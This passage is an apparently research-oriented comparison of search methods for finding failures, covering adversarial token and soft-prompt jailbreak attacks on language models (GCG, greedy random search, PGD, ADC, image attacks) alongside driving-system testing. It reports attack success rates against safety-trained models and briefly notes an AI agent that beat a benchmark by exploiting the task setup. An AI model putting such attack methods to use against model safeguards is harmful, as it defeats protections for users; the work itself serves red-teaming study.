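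The two methods differ in more than their use of the gradient, though. Random search changes groups of tokens at random, while GCG tries a large batch of single-token changes and picks the best. A test to isolate the gradient's effect would fill GCG's shortlist with random tokens and leave the rest of the method unchanged. *May I have your Attention?* ran a similar test on one defended model and found no significant advantage for GCG. Some of the gap in *Claudini* may therefore come from how the methods propose and accept changes.

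One of the AI agents, GPT-5.5, beat all 33 methods by using the target itself as part of the starting input, which was possible because the input is longer than the target. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this lowered the loss on new targets to 0.04, compared with 7.62 for GCG. The researchers excluded the result from their main comparison because it exploits the task rather than improving the search. It still shows that a tester can gain more from knowing something about the problem than from changing how the search chooses the next token.

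### Random proposals guided by the loss

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, had much more success with random changes. They look for 100-token inputs that contain no request but still make a model begin a harmful response. Their objective is the token-forcing loss for the opening of that response.

Their greedy random search starts from 100 copies of a neutral token and works through the positions in order. At each position, it draws five replacement tokens at random, measures the loss with each, and keeps the best one only if it lowers the loss. The budget of 100,000 evaluations allows 20,000 steps, so the search visits each position 200 times and tries 1,000 random tokens there.

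They ran it on 50 goals for each of four models. A language model judged the responses, and an attack succeeded only if one response received the highest score for both harmfulness and relevance to the goal. The last column below counts every failed search as 100,000 evaluations.

| Target model | Success rate | Evaluations in successful searches | Evaluations per success, all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
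| Mistral-7B | 90% | 18,272 | 29,000 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64% | 38,229 | 94,000 |
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 33,536 | 95,000 |
| Gemma-7B | 52% | 49,182 | 141,000 |

With a 20-token target phrase, the full budget is about 1.7 × 10^17 operations for a 7-billion-parameter model. This is close to the budget in *Claudini*, where random search barely improved on an even guess. Differences between the tasks probably explain that weak result. A harmful response usually opens with ordinary words, so once the first few are likely, the model tends to produce the rest. Random tokens don't predict one another, so each has to be forced separately. Rando and Vaiter also had 100 positions to change instead of 15, which gives the search many more ways to improve.

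The success rates may be somewhat too high. The judge read the responses from every step of a search, and the best one counted, so a single wrong verdict could make a failed search count as a success. Generating and judging these responses also takes computation that is not included in the 100,000 evaluations.

This result shows that random proposals can be good enough when the loss reliably identifies which ones to keep. The search is still guided, even without gradients, because every accepted token builds on earlier ones. Independent sampling of 100-token inputs would have had no such help. Rando and Vaiter didn't test independent sampling, and they leave a comparison with GCG to later work.

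They also report that their task takes many more evaluations than ordinary suffix attacks. Earlier researchers reached 100% success on the same goals and models using a similar random search with a strong prompt template. The template makes the failure easy enough for even a crude search to find.

### Random tokens against text classifiers

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared GCG with independent random draws in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They fine-tuned language models to classify text, for example film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker adds ten tokens to a text and succeeds if a correct classification becomes wrong. No judge is needed because the right label is known.

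The random attack replaces all ten tokens in each of up to 500 trials. The GCG attack runs for ten rounds with 128 candidates each. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, GCG uses the equivalent of 1,310 forward passes, about 2.6 times the random attack's maximum.

We can correct for this without rerunning the experiment. If a share s of the texts survives 500 independent random draws, we should expect at least s^2.62 to survive 1,310 draws, however much the texts differ in difficulty. Random search with GCG's compute would therefore have succeeded on at most about 1 − s^2.62 of the texts. The table shows some of the film review results, including those for three kinds of adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on attacked inputs.

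| Classifier | Random, 500 trials | Random, upper limit at equal compute | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, not hardened | 73% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not hardened | 93% | 98% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on stored GCG attacks | 8% | 20% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, trained on altered embeddings | 3% | 8% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, trained on altered internal values | 6% | 15% | 10% |

On the unhardened film review classifiers, 500 random draws already find a failure for most texts, and equal compute could eliminate GCG's lead. On an unhardened spam filter, however, GCG succeeded on 96% of texts and random tokens on 55%, and equal compute would raise the rate for random tokens to about 88% at most. Hardening makes failures rarer, and GCG then has a clear advantage on some models. Across the 18 hardened classifiers in the study, GCG did better than random tokens on 16, tied on one and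 did worse on one. It also beat the equal-compute upper limit for random tokens on 15, but often by only a few percentage points, and each rate comes from only 100 texts.

GCG did worse than random tokens on only one hardened classifier, where it succeeded on 26% of texts and random tokens on 38%. He et al. suggest that the random suffixes exploited a bias towards positive labels that GCG didn't expose. GCG's ten rounds all build on one starting suffix, while the random attack tries up to 500 unrelated suffixes. If a weakness is widespread, trying many different suffixes can work better than using a gradient to improve one.

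These results don't isolate the effect of the gradient, because GCG also keeps its best suffix after each round, while the random attack starts afresh each time. The greedy search from Rando and Vaiter would be a useful third method in the same test.

### A random baseline with its sensors off

Haq and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning beat random testing at finding violations by TransFuser, a neural network that steers a simulated car from camera and laser data. The search could change the driving of the car in front, the movement of a pedestrian, and the weather. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) and found that the advantage came from how the software counted collisions.

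A software setting controlled whether the random baseline received collision reports from the simulator's sensors. Without those reports, the software counted a collision only if the measured distance between two objects reached zero. The distance often stayed slightly above zero when the objects touched, so the software missed many of the baseline's collisions. Reinforcement learning didn't have this problem, because its code set the distance to the failure threshold whenever a sensor reported contact.

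Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of three routes, with four hours per run. The table shows the average number of violations per run across six kinds of requirement.

| Route | Reinforcement learning | Random, sensors on | Random, sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. The reinforcement learner had learned hardly anything, because it stored its experience in a table with one row for each exact combination of 19 measurements, such as positions and speeds, and almost never encountered the same combination twice. It treated a car at 20.0 metres and a car at 20.1 metres as unrelated cases, so it could not use the smoothness that numerical optimisers rely on.

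The objective also steered the search poorly. After finding the easy violations, the search spent the rest of its time on collisions with fixed objects, because the car was often near one and the reward rose as it got closer. Such collisions almost never happened.

Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, and rewarded only collisions with the car in front. This time, guided search caused about twice as many of these collisions as random testing on two of the three routes, the straight road and the right turn. On the straight road, it also found the first one about an hour earlier on average.

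On the left turn, the network found fewer failures than random testing, although it earned more reward. It was rewarded for bringing the other car close to the vehicle under test, so it learned to steer the car towards the vehicle, but the two rarely collided. Random actions tended to cancel out, so the other car drove nearly straight on, hit an obstacle and stopped in the vehicle's path.

In *DeepQTest* (2023), reinforcement learning also caused more collisions in Baidu Apollo, a commercial driving system, than random and greedy testing did, and in less time. The paper compared three reward functions on four roads, and the one based on the time remaining before a collision worked best overall. It accounts for closing speed, so a car that is near but moving away doesn't earn a high reward.

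### Genetic search on two braking systems

*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (2023) shows more clearly what a guided search gains and misses. Klück, Li and colleagues tested two prototype emergency braking systems in simulated scenarios with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. All methods used the same list of parameters and values, and most had a budget of about 980 tests.

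The genetic search started with 40 random scenarios and ran for five generations, favouring scenarios with a short time to collision. Six runs made up one set of tests, and the researchers repeated both the genetic and the random sets ten times. Combinatorial testing builds a list of tests in which every valid pair of parameter values occurs at least once, and doesn't use results to choose new tests. A larger version covers every combination of three values and needs 21,418 tests.

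| Method | Tests per set | Failing tests, system 1 | Failing tests, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 837–1,024 | 19.9% | 42.1% |
| Random | 978 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| All pairs of values | 978 | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| All triples of values | 21,418 | 8.6% | 8.9% |

Guided search found many more failures than random search. The genetic search found five times as many failures per test as random sampling on the first system and twelve times as many on the second. Choosing each test took little compute compared with running the simulation, so an equal number of tests is close to equal compute.

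Guided search loses nearly all its advantage when a tester needs only one failure. At a failure rate of 4%, random sampling takes 25 tests on average to find one. The genetic search's first 40 scenarios are also random and would contain at least one failure about 80% of the time, so the tester would usually have a failure before guidance started.

The genetic search was also worse than random sampling at finding different kinds of failure. On the first system, it found frontal collisions with the second pedestrian in three of its ten sets, while random sampling found them in five. Klück and colleagues explain that the search concentrated on the first pedestrian, who was easier to hit, which left fewer tests for the second.

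On the second system, neither method found this type of collision in any of its ten sets, which totaled more than 9,000 tests per method. The list of pairs produced one such collision in 978 tests, and the list of triples produced 286. At the same rate as the list of triples, random sampling would have found about 130, so the random tests must have had a different mix of scenarios. A likely reason is that the testers drew every value independently and then threw out invalid combinations, which could leave very few scenarios with two pedestrians, so a better sampling distribution would have helped more here than a better search.

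### When guidance pays

A guided search usually has a cost before it finds anything, such as training a policy or running the first trials for a surrogate. Suppose that cost is K trials. After it, each guided trial finds a failure with probability q, and each random trial finds one with probability p. If all trials take the same compute, finding m failures takes fewer trials with guidance when

$$K+\frac{m}{q}<\frac{m}{p}$$

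For example, Warner and colleagues tested a truck planner that rarely failed. In their test, p was probably below 0.15%, K was 1,000 training runs and q was 94.6%. Even at the highest plausible value of p, guided search would have used fewer runs than random search by the second failure, or by the ninth if we count the 4,500 runs used to choose the settings. Larger sensor errors account for part of that gain.

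For the emergency braking systems, p was about 4%. With the same 1,000 training runs and the same q, guided search would need fewer total runs than random search only from the 42nd failure onward. On the unhardened film review classifiers, 500 random trials per text broke at least 73% of the texts, so using 1,000 trials to prepare for each text would not reduce the total number of trials for most of them.

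A good objective raises q, but a misleading one can push it below p, as happened on the left turn in the study by Giamattei and colleagues. Guided search then never makes up for the compute spent on training, however many failures the tester wants to find. A falling distance or loss doesn't rule this out, because the distance on that route fell throughout training. The tester also has to check that the number of actual failures is rising.

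Before training anything, a tester can run a few hundred random trials. If 300 of them produce no failure, the failure rate under random search is below 1% with 95% confidence, and guided search is probably worth trying. A tester who doesn't trust the search objective can alternate guided and random trials. The first failure then takes at most twice as many trials as the faster method would have needed alone.

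## Does continuity itself make failures easier to find?

Driving testers use numerical optimisers, while testers of language models don't. The most common explanation is that a driving scenario can be changed by small amounts, such as a centimetre in the gap between two cars, whereas a token can only be replaced with another token. Comparing a driving search with a prompt search can't test this explanation, because the systems, the objectives and the resources needed for each trial also differ. A better test keeps the model fixed and changes only the type of input. This is possible because some language models accept images as well as text, and a tester with white-box access can feed a model arbitrary vectors in place of tokens.

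### Images and text

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make chatbots produce toxic phrases of one to three tokens. The text attacks could choose up to 30 tokens. On Vicuna, a discrete search called ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time, and GBDA, a method based on continuous relaxation, at most 1%. The researchers then used images to attack four models that accept them as well as text. Starting from random pixels, every image attack succeeded within 500 steps of ordinary gradient descent on the token-forcing loss.

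The closest comparison is with Mini GPT-4, which is built on Vicuna and leaves its weights unchanged. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which Vicuna processes as if they were token embeddings. The text and image searches used the same kind of loss, and both had gradients, so neither factor can explain the gap between 8% and 100%.

The weakness to image inputs could come from their size rather than their continuity. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, or about 1.2 million bits, while thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contain about 450 bits. A survey, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), attributes the weakness to the high dimension of image inputs and doesn't mention continuity. A tester could separate the two explanations by letting the search change only a few pixels, but Carlini and colleagues put no tight limit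 on the changes.

The encoder also affects how large a change is needed to cause a failure. LLaVA, another of the four models, failed after image changes only a fifth to a third as large as those the others needed.

Much of the gap also came from weak text searches. Carlini and colleagues tested two of them, ARCA and GBDA, on GPT-2 problems that brute force had already solved. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to choose, ARCA still solved 30.6%. Failing to find a toxic prompt for Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that none existed, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would find some.

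A month later, Zou and colleagues published GCG, which usually made Vicuna-7B produce exact strings much longer than these toxic phrases. GCG also searched over discrete text, so the 2023 comparison greatly overstated how much continuity matters.

Later work confirms that changing an image's pixels gives a lot of control over how a model represents it. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, made unnoticeable changes to images so that a model's embedding of each image matched its embedding of an unrelated text. They report success in every case, but the result covers only changes to images, not changes to text.

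### Free embedding vectors

Embedding vectors allow a cleaner comparison, because the model, the objective and the place in the prompt can all stay the same. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, added vectors to a request and updated all of them at once by

$$e \leftarrow e-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L)$$

where L is the token-forcing loss and α the step size. Each step moves every coordinate by α in whichever direction lowers the loss. The vectors don't have to match any token.

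The search triggered the target phrase after nine steps on average, which Schwinn and colleagues call four orders of magnitude faster than comparable discrete attacks. That is roughly right for a full GCG run. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, nine steps take the equivalent of 27 forward passes, while 500 GCG steps take 257,500. GCG takes about 56 times as many steps, and each step takes about 170 times as much computation because GCG has to check 512 candidates and the search over vectors checks none. However, this compares the vector search's average with GCG's maximum budget, and GCG can also succeed early. Schwinn and colleagues also took the discrete results from other papers.

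Free vectors also enlarge the set of possible inputs, which includes every real token's embedding and all the other points in the vector space. With a single free vector, at least one step of the search produced a response without a refusal phrase for 99.4% of requests to Vicuna and for all requests to the other models. Only about 32,000 real tokens could go in the same place, so trying all of them would take fewer passes than one GCG run. This would show whether free vectors make failures easier to reach or only add failures that no text can cause.

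Giving the search more numbers to adjust didn't always produce more of the failures the tester wanted. In another experiment, Schwinn and colleagues attacked a Llama-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Without an attack, the model answered 3.6% of 55 questions correctly. One free vector, optimised on all the questions together, raised this to 30.9%, but twenty vectors raised it only to 25.5%. The vectors were optimised to make the model begin its response affirmatively, and a search with more numbers to adjust can achieve that without drawing out the right answer. Sampling 100 random responses to each unchanged question reached 27.8%, almost as high as the best attack.

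### Soft tokens and rounding

No user can type a free vector. A tester who wants a prompt has to get back to real tokens, and continuous relaxation builds this return into the search. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, use a method (PGD) that repeats five steps:

1. Represent each position as a soft token, a list of weights over the whole vocabulary that add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings.
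2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and move all the weights at all positions in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Repair the weights, which may now be negative or have the wrong sum. The method subtracts the same number from each and sets negative results to zero. With three tokens, weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.
4. Push each position towards one token by limiting the Gini index, 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.375 for the repaired weights. A limit of 0.2 would move them to about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.
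5. Round each position to its heaviest token, measure the true loss of that prompt, and save it if it is the best so far. The search then continues from the soft tokens.

Rounding can undo much of the progress. In the earlier three-token example, the embeddings of A, B and C were 0, 1 and 3, and the loss was 2 + (u − 1)². Suppose the vocabulary contains only A and C. Gradient descent converges to a mix of two-thirds A and one-third C, which has an embedding of 1 and a loss of 2. Rounding to a single token gives A, which raises the loss to 3 and lowers the probability of the target phrase from 13.5% to 5%.

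With a limit of 0.2 on the Gini index, the best mixture is about 89% A, with a loss of 2.44. Rounding then adds 0.56 to the loss, instead of 1 without the limit, but the final prompt is still A. When the prompt has a single position, the limit only brings the soft loss closer to the loss after rounding. It can also improve the result in a longer prompt, because the search can adjust the other positions once one of them is nearly fixed.

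How hard should the search push, and when? Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, tie the answer to progress. Their method, ADC, allows each position a mixture of S tokens, where

$$S=\exp(\text{number of target tokens that the model still predicts wrongly})$$

The method keeps the S largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales. With ten wrong predictions, S is about 22,000, which hardly limits the mix of tokens. S falls to 20 with three wrong predictions and to 1 with none, at which point every position holds a real token. If S is 1.2 and there are twenty positions, four randomly chosen positions may mix two tokens and the other sixteen must hold one.

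Hu and colleagues also avoid computing the weights from unrestricted numbers with a softmax function, a common way of keeping weights valid. With softmax, the gradient for each token is proportional to its current weight, so a weight that has dropped close to zero can hardly recover. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) instead multiplies each weight by exp(−η × gradient), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the weights. A follow-up, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), adds a penalty for the distance between the soft tokens and their rounded version.

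Geisler and colleagues compared methods on 100 requests to Vicuna, with 60 seconds for each. PGD succeeded on 87%, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%, counting any response without a refusal phrase as a success. The four-point difference between PGD and GCG could easily be due to chance. They also claim that PGD is up to ten times faster, but they calculated this by running 25 requests in parallel and dividing the time among them, while memory limits held GCG to 256 candidates per step, half its usual number.

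Removing the explicit push towards one token raised the average loss only from 0.078 to 0.085, which is within the measurement error. The repair in step 3 already sets many weights to zero, and in one run the two projections together reduced the options from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. Even so, the search sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better rounded prompt. Geisler and colleagues conclude that effective real prompts are much harder to find than effective soft ones.

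Hu and colleagues report that ADC had the highest success rate on seven of eight models in HarmBench. On a model trained by its developers to resist token-level attacks, ADC succeeded on 26.5% of requests, while earlier token-level methods scored close to zero. ADC runs 16 searches in parallel for up to 5,000 steps. Hu and colleagues put its compute at 93% of GCG's, counting a backward pass as equal to a forward pass. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, as is conventional, ADC uses about 24% more compute than GCG.

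### Relaxation at equal compute

*Claudini* gives relaxed and discrete searches the same budget and compares them on random target strings. The table shows the average loss per target token, and lower is better. PGD, ADC and the agent-designed method use relaxation, and the others swap real tokens.

| Search method | Average of five models | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
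| GCG | 4.43 | 4.15 | 7.62 | 1.78 |
| PGD | 4.44 | 3.54 | 7.12 | 1.88 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.63 | 8.62 | 0.27 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 3.05 | 5.32 | 1.68 |
| ADC, tuned | 6.03 | 10.89 | 5.24 | 1.27 |
| Best tuned method (I-GCG) | 2.51 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 1.86 |
| Agent-designed method (v82) | 1.85 | 4.49 | 0.27 | 1.41 |

Without tuning, GCG, PGD and ADC are practically tied on average. If continuity by itself made this search easier, the relaxed methods, PGD and ADC, should have beaten GCG. Other relaxed methods did far worse. GBDA averaged 11.01, and COLD-Attack ranked last in the benchmark.

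Despite the tie, results varied widely between models. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC's loss of 0.27 corresponds to a probability of about 76% per target token, compared with 17% for GCG. On Llama-2-7B, ADC did much worse than GCG. Tuning on Qwen-2.5-7B improved ADC there but raised its loss on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89. Settings that suit one model's embeddings apparently don't carry over to another's. GCG was less sensitive to the settings and improved on both models.

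The best evidence for relaxation is the method that an AI agent built from ADC. It reduces the gradient that passes through the model's normalisation layers, a technique from an earlier discrete method, and sums the losses of its parallel searches so that their number doesn't affect the learning rate. It averages 1.85, well below the 2.51 of the best tuned discrete method. A second agent, based on a different language model, independently reached the same basic idea.

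But on Llama-2-7B, the agent-designed method reached a loss of 4.49, worse than tuned GCG's 3.05 and slightly worse than untuned GCG. Losses varied a lot between target strings, so the exact gap is uncertain. The agent had used Llama-2-7B for 44 of its 100 experiments, so unfamiliarity with the model can't explain the result. Several of the agent's other variants of ADC ended with losses above 10 on Qwen-2.5-7B, worse than plain ADC. Relaxation can therefore support a very good search, but how well it works depends heavily on the details of the method and on the model.

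### Coordinates for text

A tester can also describe whole texts by measurements or features and search over those descriptions instead of over tokens. Every trial uses a real text, so nothing is lost in rounding.

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) applies the surrogate models from driving to a pool of texts. One Gaussian process predicts which text in the pool is most worth editing, and another predicts which small edit of it will score highest. The target model responds to the edited text, and a classifier gives a score between −1 and 1. To limit computation, the method uses only a sample of past trials for fitting. The inputs are still discrete, but the surrogate is smooth because it assumes that similar texts get similar scores, as does the network that Zymet and colleagues used.

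*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes texts by features that people can name. Its tests of in-car navigation assistants use 13 features, which cover the content of a request (such as venue, cuisine and minimum rating), its style (such as slang and politeness), and disturbances such as missing words. A language model writes a request with the chosen features, the assistant answers, and the search scores the answer. A genetic algorithm then combines and alters the feature lists of the most promising requests.

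These coordinates are discrete. Ratings of 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which preserves their order. Hospital, bar and restaurant become 0, 1 and 2, but the distances between these numbers are meaningless, so the algorithm swaps or replaces such values instead of averaging them. The features still give each request useful neighbours. Two requests that differ only in politeness ask for the same venue, so a weakness that depends on the venue will probably show up in both.

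Sorokin and colleagues report up to 4.3 times as many failures as their baselines, and 2.5 times as many on average. One baseline chose features at random from the same lists, so comparing against it gives better evidence that guiding the search helps than comparing against an unrelated method would. In the safety tests, the same language model scored responses during the search and decided afterwards which ones were failures, so some of the extra failures may be responses it misjudged. On the weaker models, the search found less variety than random choice. On DeepSeek-V3, its failures covered 79% of the groups of similar failures, compared with 89% for random choice. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were rarer, it covered 98% and random choice covered 96%.

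### Graded feedback without continuity

All the successful searches in these comparisons had a graded objective. Perhaps driving searches work well because they can measure how close a scenario comes to failure, and continuous inputs matter little.

The made-up cut-in scenario, with its robustness of g − v − v²/12 for gap g and closing speed v, can separate the two. Suppose the tester may use only gaps in steps of 3 metres from 15 to 60 and whole-number speeds from 0 to 12. This leaves 208 discrete scenarios, of which nine end in a collision. The tester starts near the middle, tries one neighbour in each direction, and then goes as far as possible in the directions that lowered the robustness:

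| Trial | Gap | Closing speed | Robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 m | 6 m/s | 30.0 | Pass |
| 2 | 36 m | 6 m/s | 27.0 | Pass |
| 3 | 39 m | 7 m/s | 27.9 | Pass |
| 4 | 15 m | 12 m/s | −9.0 | Fail |

With the graded objective, the search finds a collision on the fourth trial, even though the inputs are discrete. If the tester sees only the verdicts, three passes give no reason to try the fourth scenario rather than one with a longer gap or a lower speed. Restoring the continuous inputs doesn't help, because the verdict is also "pass" at 38.9 metres and at 38.99. The verdict's slope is zero everywhere except at the boundary of the failure region, where the verdict jumps from pass to fail.

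Graded feedback isn't enough either, because the search also needs neighbouring scenarios with similar grades. If someone numbers the 208 scenarios at random, like tokens in a vocabulary, and hides the gaps and speeds, each trial still returns an exact robustness but reveals nothing about the other numbers. Averaged over all such numberings, every method that avoids repeats needs 20.9 trials to find a failure, by the formula from Igel and Toussaint. Continuous inputs often supply neighbours with similar grades, but an ordered grid often does too.

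Some prompts also have neighbours with similar results, because replacing one token leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and often only partly changes the token-forcing loss. This was enough for Rando and Vaiter's greedy random search, which used real tokens and no gradients. Tree search over random seeds also found such neighbours among runs with the same beginning.

In driving, Awasthi and colleagues changed the objective while keeping the continuous parameters, and their comparison also favours graded feedback. But their two objectives measured different failures, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of grading. Sorokin and colleagues likewise use a score from 0 to 1 in their safety tests because they consider a yes-or-no verdict insufficient during the search. Running the same genetic algorithm with only the verdict would directly test whether the graded score helps.

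A tester can turn a yes-or-no judge into a graded objective by sampling many responses and counting the failures, but this takes a lot of samples when failures are rare. Suppose a new wording raises the chance of a failing response from 1% to 1.1%. The tester would need about 83,000 responses to each version for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the failing response has a known opening whose probability also rises from 1% to 1.1%, the token-forcing loss falls from 4.61 to 4.51, and the tester can measure that with one forward pass per version.

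The loss takes less compute because it measures only the probability of one particular phrase. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces it with a reward that a classifier assigns to the model's sampled responses, which is closer to what the tester wants to find. This reward can guide the search only if some samples score higher than others. A lack of such differences probably contributed to REINFORCE-GCG's poor result in *Claudini*, although sampling 16 responses per step also used part of its budget.

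## Does the price of one trial explain the choice of method?

A driving simulation can take minutes, so a tester who has time for only a few hundred has good reason to fit a surrogate model to the results. A forward pass through a language model takes a fraction of a second, and a graphics processor can run many at once, so a token search can test hundreds of candidates at every step. On this explanation, the choice of method depends on how much computing time a trial takes and has little to do with whether the search is over numbers or words.

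### What one day buys

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports timed tests of two driving systems, Autoware Mini in the CARLA simulator and FrenetiX in BeamNG.tech, on a machine with one graphics processor. Other simulations take far longer, such as a satellite model cited in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours. For text, *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 9.2 seconds for a GCG step with 512 candidates on Llama-2-7B, also with one graphics processor.

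| Trial | Time per trial | Trials per day |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian, CARLA | 30 s | 2,900 |
| Highway lane change, BeamNG.tech | 320 s | 270 |
| Satellite model | 84 min | 17 |
| One GCG candidate, Llama-2-7B | 0.018 s | 4.8 million |

The ratios are rough because the processors differed, but a tester can try well over a thousand times as many candidate prompts in a day as CARLA runs. This difference explains why an exact Gaussian process suits driving and not GCG. Fitting one to 100 simulations takes negligible time compared with a 30-second run. Fitting one to the 256,000 trials of a full GCG run would take about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly the same as 3,300 forward passes, and the tester would have to repeat the fit as trials were added.

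Even when each trial is fast, though, finding a failure can take a long time. A full GCG run of 500 steps takes 77 minutes at this speed, as long as about 150 CARLA runs. At the 69% success rate that Zhao and colleagues measured, that is nearly two hours per success. A genetic search in the detailed simulators, without a surrogate, took 2.4 minutes per failure in the braking scenario and 22 minutes in BeamNG.tech. The token search is harder because it must produce a failure for one particular request, while the driving search can count any violation. Still, if total search time determined the need for a surrogate, token searches would need one more than driving searches do.

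Sorokin and colleagues' results also allow a more direct test. They compared the genetic search with a version that uses a surrogate to predict each scenario's score and skips the simulation when the prediction is clearly a pass or a failure, even allowing for its margin of error. A CARLA run takes about 30 seconds in both of their Autoware scenarios, but the surrogate helped in only one. It raised the average number of failures per search from 76 to 164 in the braking scenario and lowered it from 129 to 88 in the cut-in scenario. Slow simulation is a reason to use a surrogate, but the surrogate also has to predict well, and how well it predicts depends on the scenario.

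### Mixing detailed and simplified simulators

Driving testers can also reduce computing time by running some trials in a simpler simulator. In SimFusion, the simplified simulators give the vehicle the true positions of obstacles instead of simulated sensor readings, and use simpler physics. Sorokin and colleagues first ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained a classifier to predict when the two would give the same pass-or-fail result. During the search, they run a scenario in the simplified simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. At the end, they check all reported failures in the detailed simulator.

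The table gives averages over six searches, and every method had the same time limit within a scenario. For the surrogate, "tests" includes scenarios that it evaluated without a simulation.

| Scenario | Detailed only: tests | Detailed only: failures | Surrogate: tests | Surrogate: failures | SimFusion: tests | SimFusion: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, CARLA | 360 | 76 | 310 | 164 | 410 | 247 |
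| Cut-in, CARLA | 320 | 129 | 825 | 88 | 305 | 177 |
| Lane change, BeamNG.tech | 70 | 16 | 267 | 37 | 118 | 44 |

SimFusion found the most failures in every scenario, but faster trials explain little of this. In the braking scenario, it ran 14% more tests than the detailed-only search and found 3.2 times as many failures. In the cut-in scenario, it ran fewer tests, each slightly slower on average, but found 38% more failures.

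The classifier doesn't explain most of SimFusion's gain either, although Sorokin and colleagues credit it with the improvement. On the lane change, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random. The random version must therefore have found about 36 failures per search, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone and 44 for SimFusion. Using two simulators, even without the classifier, thus accounted for about 70% of the gain over the detailed simulator alone. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that this may be because each simulator gives the search a different landscape to follow.

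The simplified simulators would have been poor replacements for the detailed ones. Their runs took between a quarter and just over half as long, so moving every trial to them would have cut the total running time to a quarter at best. They also detected only 11% of Autoware's failures and 25% of FrenetiX's. Sorokin and colleagues rechecked a sample of tests that had passed in the simplified simulator, and 20% of the braking tests and 16% of the lane-change tests failed in the detailed one.

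*A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) instead proposes replacing the vehicle's perception network with a small model that approximates the network's output from a short description of the scene. The tester then doesn't need realistic sensor images or the large network that processes them.

Reinforcement learning can use several simulators too. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, start the learner in the simulator that needs the least computation. An action becomes "known" once the learner has tried it enough times in a given state. After ten known actions in a row, the learner moves to a more accurate simulator, and it can move back when it reaches unfamiliar states. What it learns passes in both directions, so runs in the more accurate simulator also correct the less accurate model.

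Early in training, this learner found up to six times as many failures per sample as one that used only the accurate simulator, but the advantage disappeared by the time both converged. This fits the idea that the choice of method depends on how much computation a trial takes, since a simpler simulator should help most when the tester can run the accurate one only a few times. The evidence is thin, however, because the test was a pursuit on a grid of sixteen cells, and the simpler simulator differed by ignoring puddles that slow movement. Both simulators were so simple that the experiment measured savings in samples, not in time.

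### Small models that screen prompts

Token searchers have cheap stand-ins as well, which already counts against a strict version of the price explanation. Probe Sampling, the method that Zhao and colleagues introduce, uses a small draft model to screen GCG's candidates:

1. Draw 512 candidates as in ordinary GCG, and compute the loss of all of them on the draft model.
2. Compute the loss of a small random subset, the probe set, on the target model.
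3. Compare how the two models rank the probe set.
4. Keep the candidates with the lowest draft loss, fewer of them if the rankings agree well, and compute their loss on the target.
5. Continue from the best candidate that the target model has evaluated.

With k candidates in the probe set and d_i the difference between the two ranks of candidate i, the agreement score and the number of candidates kept are

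$$\alpha = 1-\frac{3\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}, \qquad n=\max\left\{1,\ \frac{(1-\alpha)\,512}{R}\right\}$$

where R is a setting that shrinks the shortlist further. Suppose k is 32 and R is 8. If the rankings agree perfectly, the target evaluates one candidate beyond the probe set. Zhao and colleagues describe a score of 0 as no agreement, but the formula gives 0 only when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. Two unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average. A useless draft model would therefore still discard 480 of the 512 candidates, and the search would amount to GCG with about 64 random candidates per step. That smaller GCG is the right baseline for judging what the draft model adds.

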